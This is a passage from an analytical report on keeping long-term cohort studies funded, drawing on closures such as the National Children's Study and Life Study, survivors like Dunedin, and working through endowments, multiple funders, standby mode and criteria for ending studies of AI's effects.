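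A funder could have found the design and cost problems for a small fraction of $1.3 billion. A year of trial recruitment in a few towns would have shown how hard it was to find families at home, and an independent estimate of the lifetime cost would have started the argument with Congress before NIH signed up 40 centres.

### Other closures and near-closures

Britain's Life Study failed faster and more cheaply. University College London planned to follow around 80,000 babies, but in October 2015 the study and its funders announced that it would close because of "serious challenges encountered in recruiting participants". McKie (2015), in *Big longitudinal social study halted by lack of recruits*, reports that only 249 women had joined by September, when the organisers had hoped for more than 16,000. The study had spent over £9 million. That is a lot for 249 recruits, but only about 1% of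 what the American study cost, because the funders stopped within a year of the launch.

The Framingham Heart Study, which had followed more than 5,000 adults in a Massachusetts town since 1948, nearly closed in 1970. A government committee recommended ending the participants' medical examinations because it believed that researchers had adequately tested the main hypotheses, and the American Medical Association stopped contributing the same year. Thomas Dawber, a former director, raised $500,000 from private sources, and the government later resumed its funding, according to The Independent. The committee's reasoning was sensible given what it knew, but further work linked high blood pressure to stroke and showed the benefits of "good" cholesterol. The study had funding trouble again in 2013, when The Scientist reported that 19 of its 90 staff would lose their jobs because of budget cuts.

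More recently, American studies have lost funding for reasons unrelated to their quality. The Women's Health Initiative has collected data on more than 160,000 women since the 1990s and was still following over 40,000 in April 2025, when the US health department said it would end the contracts of all four regional centres. *In a reversal, the Trump administration restores funding for women's health study* (Stein, 2025) reports that the department reversed the decision within days. The department explained that NIH had exceeded its targets for reducing contracts, which suggests that officials cut the study to meet a target, not because they doubted its value. The restoration was official by 9 May, according to *Women's Health Initiative funding officially restored* (The Cancer Letter, 2025). A new cohort study of AI would lack the fame and well-placed supporters that helped the Women's Health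 Initiative regain its funding so quickly.

The Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network (DIAN), which follows families with rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's disease in middle age, had to wait much longer. In 2020 NIH committed $29 million over five years, "pending availability of funds", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *$29 million for new phase of international Alzheimer’s study* (2020). Michigan Public's *Studying these young Alzheimer's patients led to breakthroughs. Trump cut the funding* (2026) reports that at the next renewal, NIH rejected DIAN's application for a grant that would have paid $13 million in its first year. NIH instead offered about $8 million to cover the year and stopped paying for the foreign sites, which the Alzheimer's Association, a charity, kept going temporarily. In May 2026 the network was maintaining only essential functions.

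In November 2026 NIH awarded the inherited Alzheimer's network $43 million over five years, and the network plans to double its number of participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *$43 million extends global study of inherited Alzheimer’s disease* (2026). The award averages $8.6 million a year, about a third less than the network requested for the first year of its rejected renewal. NIH's terms for the ABCD extension also rule out passing grant money to foreign partners, so a funder planning an AI cohort in several countries should find separate money in each.

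Other studies lost their funding. CBS News' *Scientists are fighting for their halted funds* reports that NIH ended a Pittsburgh study of dementia risk among Black Americans in its fifth and final year, after spending more than $8 million. The researchers say NIH told them the study was "not science". Roderick Blair, who had taken part for four years, expected his neighbours to conclude that the scientists had taken what they wanted and left. In March 2025 NIH reportedly withdrew money from a diabetes study that had run for three decades. Marcus's *Trump administration cuts funding to long-term diabetes study* says the researchers did not know why, but suspected it was because Columbia University, which helped to distribute the money, was in a dispute with the government.

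### Studies that lasted

The Dunedin Study in New Zealand has followed nearly 1,000 people for more than 52 years, according to the University of Otago. Early results helped keep it funded. When the participants were five, researchers found surprisingly high rates of health problems such as glue ear, and the founding director used these findings to persuade the country's medical research council to pay for another six years.

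Otago Daily Times' *Dunedin Study at 50* reports that 94% of the Dunedin study's remaining members return for each assessment. The study flies members home from abroad and sends staff to those in prison or hospital, according to New Zealand Story. This must be expensive per person, but the total stays small because the study has so few members. MBIE's *Longitudinal studies infrastructure platform* reports that the New Zealand government is paying a combined NZ$13.3 million over seven years for Dunedin and a similar study in Christchurch. Dunedin also receives money from the country's health research council and has had American grants, so no single funder has to justify the whole cost.

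The US Panel Study of Income Dynamics began in 1968 with about 4,800 families, as a short study of poverty for the federal government's anti-poverty office. That office closed, but the study continued with money from other agencies, and the National Science Foundation became its main sponsor. In 1997 its team shrank the study by cutting the sample and interviewing every two years instead of every year. The team follows children who leave home to start their own families, so young people keep joining the panel as older members die.

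Low cost, early findings and several funders probably helped both studies, but looking only at studies that survived can mislead. Framingham had important findings and still nearly closed. Money in a budget is also not safe until someone has signed a contract to spend it. Growing Up in New Zealand, which has tracked more than 6,000 children since 2009, had ministers' approval and NZ$30 million in the government's budget for the next four years. The responsible ministry still let the study's contract lapse in February 2024, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Funding for child health and wellbeing study ends*.

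### Paying in advance

The table compares five ways to protect a study. The costs are for the $60 million cohort, which needs $6 million a year.

| Protection | Guards against | Does not guard against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid in advance | Budget cuts and changes of government | Bad management, or losses on investments | About $51 million at the start |
| Several funders who renew in different years | One funder leaving | Cuts that affect all of them | More applications and reports |
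| Levy or legal settlement | Yearly arguments over the budget | Repeal, or governments spending the money elsewhere | A new law or a court case |
| Independent owner of the data | A sponsor or host taking control | Lack of money for new waves | Secure storage and a few staff |
| Standby mode | Losing touch with participants during a gap | Measurements missed during the gap | About $400,000 a year |

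An endowment is a sum that a funder invests so that it can pay for something over many years. If a study costs *A* a year for *n* years and the investments earn a return of *r* a year after inflation, the endowment has to be

*A* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*] / *r*

If *A* is $20 million, *r* is 3% and *n* is ten years, the amount needed today is about $171 million. Paying $20 million a year forever would take an endowment of *A*/*r*, or about $667 million. Based on the costs estimated earlier, $20 million a year would pay for all seven candidate studies at once, with about $2 million a year left over.

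The sum for ten years is fairly safe to plan with because it depends little on the return. If the return falls to 1%, it rises from $171 million to $189 million, whereas a permanent endowment would have to triple from $667 million to $2 billion. A permanent endowment is also poor value if AI changes quickly. About three-quarters of the $667 million would pay for years after the tenth, and at Patel's closing rate of 16%, a question has only a 17% chance of still being open after ten years. A funder with $667 million could pay for ten years of research and still have almost $500 million for questions that nobody has thought of yet.

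Many of the most likely donors hold shares in AI companies and may want to donate them. If the $171 million were all in AI shares and they lost half their value in the first month, the rest would run out during the fifth year. AI shares would probably do worst if progress stalled, which is when a ten-year study is most valuable. They would probably do best if transformative AI were about to arrive, when a ten-year study is worth least but quick answers are most urgent, so a funder of quick studies could argue for holding them. But any study that depends on AI shares has a conflict of interest, because a finding of serious harm could reduce the value of its endowment.

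Trustees should therefore sell donated shares as soon as they can and buy safer investments, such as inflation-linked government bonds that mature when each wave is due. If this reduced the return from 3% to 2%, the endowment would need to be only $9 million larger. If a donor cannot sell yet, a pledge of a fixed dollar amount is better than a pledge of shares because the donor bears any fall in the share price.

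Paying in advance protects bad studies as well as good ones. If NIH had received all $7 billion for the National Children's Study in 2008, Congress would have had little power over how NIH used it. It is safer to give the money to independent trustees who release it one wave at a time and may withhold it only for reasons the funder set out at the start.

### Funders, data and standby

Suppose a study has three funders, each paying a third of the budget, and each has a 20% chance of leaving at its next renewal. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all the funding is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a study with one funder. But the chance that at least one leaves is 49%, so the team needs a plan for working with two-thirds of the budget. Staggering the renewals, for example in years three, five and seven, gives the team time to replace a funder before the next one decides.

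Funders' decisions are often linked. Framingham lost two funders in the same year, and three agencies of one government may all face the same cuts. A government, a foundation and a foreign research council would be safer. More funders can also mean more demands on the study. Ellen Silbergeld, who advised the National Children's Study, told Undark that too many people had loaded it with "their own desires and wishes". A contract can limit this by giving each funder a fixed number of minutes in the questionnaire.

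A team that has to save money should drop tests before it drops participants, because it can restore a skipped test in a later wave, but participants who leave may not come back. One New Zealand government cut the budget of Growing Up in New Zealand so that the study would work with only 2,000 children, and the next government reversed the decision in 2018.

A levy, like the gambling levy that funds research in Britain, avoids the yearly argument over a budget, though a legislature can still repeal it. A legal settlement can provide a large sum at once. For example, 16% of a payment as large as New Mexico's $375 million verdict against Meta would cover the $60 million cohort. That money can stop or be spent on something else, as happened with the American tobacco settlement of 1998. It put about $300 million a year into a fund for public education, but after 2003 the companies had to keep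 paying into the fund only if they held almost the whole cigarette market, which they did not. States also spent much of their own share on things unrelated to smoking. The terms of a settlement meant to pay for a study should therefore name the study and send the money straight to its trustees.

Independent ownership of the data matters most when a study is short of money. After Framingham lost its government funding, the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research helped pay for it in order to gain control of the data and analysis, according to UCSF (2010), a medical university in San Francisco. A team in that position may accept terms it would once have refused, but it cannot sign away data that an independent body already owns.

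That body should also hold participants' contact details and their consent to a change of research team. When NIH reduced the number of centres in the National Children's Study, it expected researchers to pass on families' information without consulting them, according to Paneth in KFF Health News' *NIH Cancels Children's Study After 10 Years Of Work*. If participants agree at the start that a named successor may contact them, a change of team will surprise them less, and a new host can take over if the old one falls out with its government.

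Standby mode means keeping in touch with participants when there is no money to test them. For a cohort of 10,000, it might cost $40 per person per year for messages, address checks, secure storage and a few staff. Suppose the team would lose contact with 10% of participants each year without standby and 2% with it. After a three-year gap, standby would let the team reach 94% of participants instead of 73%, or about 2,100 more people. It would cost $1.2 million in total, or about $570 for each additional person kept. That is less than the price of one visit, and the team could not recreate those people's earlier measurements. A funder can set aside the $1.2 million at the start, since it is 2% of the cohort's budget.

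Putting a study on standby would work less well for AI research than for Alzheimer's research. A brain scan after a three-year gap still shows how much damage there is, but a child may have used and forgotten several chatbots in that time. An AI study on standby should therefore keep collecting data that doesn't require interviews, such as logs of which models each person used and linked school records.

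A long study can lose people as well as funding. NIH requires applicants for the ABCD extension to submit a succession plan and encourages them to identify colleagues who could grow into leadership roles. Planning like this takes little effort and helps protect any study that has to outlast its first director.

### When to end, shrink or redirect a study

A study that nobody can cancel is also a bad investment. ESRC, which funds Britain's main cohorts, has begun to write rules for ending them. In its 2025 review, it decided to stop paying for interviews in Next Steps, which has followed about 16,000 people in England since they were 13 or 14. On average, 222 researchers a year used Next Steps data, compared with 676 for the Millennium Cohort Study. ESRC plans to keep adding information from public records, so the study will still gain some new data. ESRC will also ask experts to specify in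 advance when a cohort has become too weak statistically to continue without a review.

A funder of AI studies could set similar conditions before the baseline. The thresholds below are rough suggestions.

| What a review finds | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Trial recruitment reaches less than half its target | Try one other method, then end the study |
| The estimated lifetime cost has risen by half | Pause recruitment until outsiders have checked the estimate |
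| Too few people remain to detect the effect in the decision record | End the interviews and keep linking records |
| The decision is final, or the product has disappeared | Redirect the study to another named decision, or end it |
| Few researchers use the data after the third wave | Interview less often or shorten the questionnaire |
| The remaining results are worth less than the remaining cost | End the study |

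The last condition concerns sunk cost, the money a study has already spent and cannot recover. Suppose the ten-year cohort in the AI companion example has spent $36 million by the end of its sixth year and needs another $24 million. If the question is still open, the results are worth about $282 million at Patel's closing rate, so the funder should continue. But if so many participants have left that the study would now be right only 60% of the time, the results are worth about $16 million, less than the $24 million it still needs. The funder should then end the study, even if it had already spent $360 million.

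The same calculation can justify finishing a study that was a mistake to start. Under the short forecast, with a closing rate of 35%, the results of the ten-year cohort were worth less than $3 million at the beginning, against a cost of $60 million. If the question is still open at the end of year six, they are worth about $36 million, more than the $24 million still to pay. Finishing is worthwhile because most of the waiting is over, not because of the money already spent. By this reasoning, the final year of a study is usually the worst time to cancel it. If the Pittsburgh team had spent its money evenly, it needed perhaps $2 million more to complete a dataset that had already cost $8 million.

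Reviewers will find it easier to ignore past spending if nobody tells them what it was. The funder can give them the remaining cost, the results still to come and the number of participants left, and ask whether they would pay that much for those results today. The reviewers should not include anyone who runs the study or chose it. They should also consider the alternatives. When Collins, as NIH's director, put the main National Children's Study on hold, he asked whether it was feasible within its budget, what would have to change if it was, and whether newer methods could answer its questions if it was not (Collins, 2014, *Statement on National Academy of Sciences Report on the National Children's Study*).

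A study should never be ended because of the direction of its findings, or a sponsor could use a review to suppress unwelcome results. Fixed review dates help prevent this, because a sponsor then cannot call for a review just after a wave of data collection that produced results it dislikes.

Researchers will also defend a failing study less fiercely if the money stays in their field. When NIH closed the National Children's Study, Congress had just provided $165 million for it "or research related to the Study's goals". Dean Baker, who had helped design the study, still feared that NIH would spend the money on other things. NIH later set up a programme that combines data from many existing cohorts, an approach similar to add-on modules. A funder could promise in the original grant that any money saved by closing a cohort will pay for other studies of the same decisions.

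Closing a study properly also costs money. The team has to tell participants why it is ending, give them any results they were promised and prepare the data for other researchers. NIH did prepare the data from the National Children's Study, and qualified researchers can apply to use its records and more than 250,000 stored samples. But according to Paneth, NIH badly handled the emails and letters that told families about the closure. Those families may be harder to recruit for another study. Before the first child joins a study, a funder should therefore set aside the money to close it properly.
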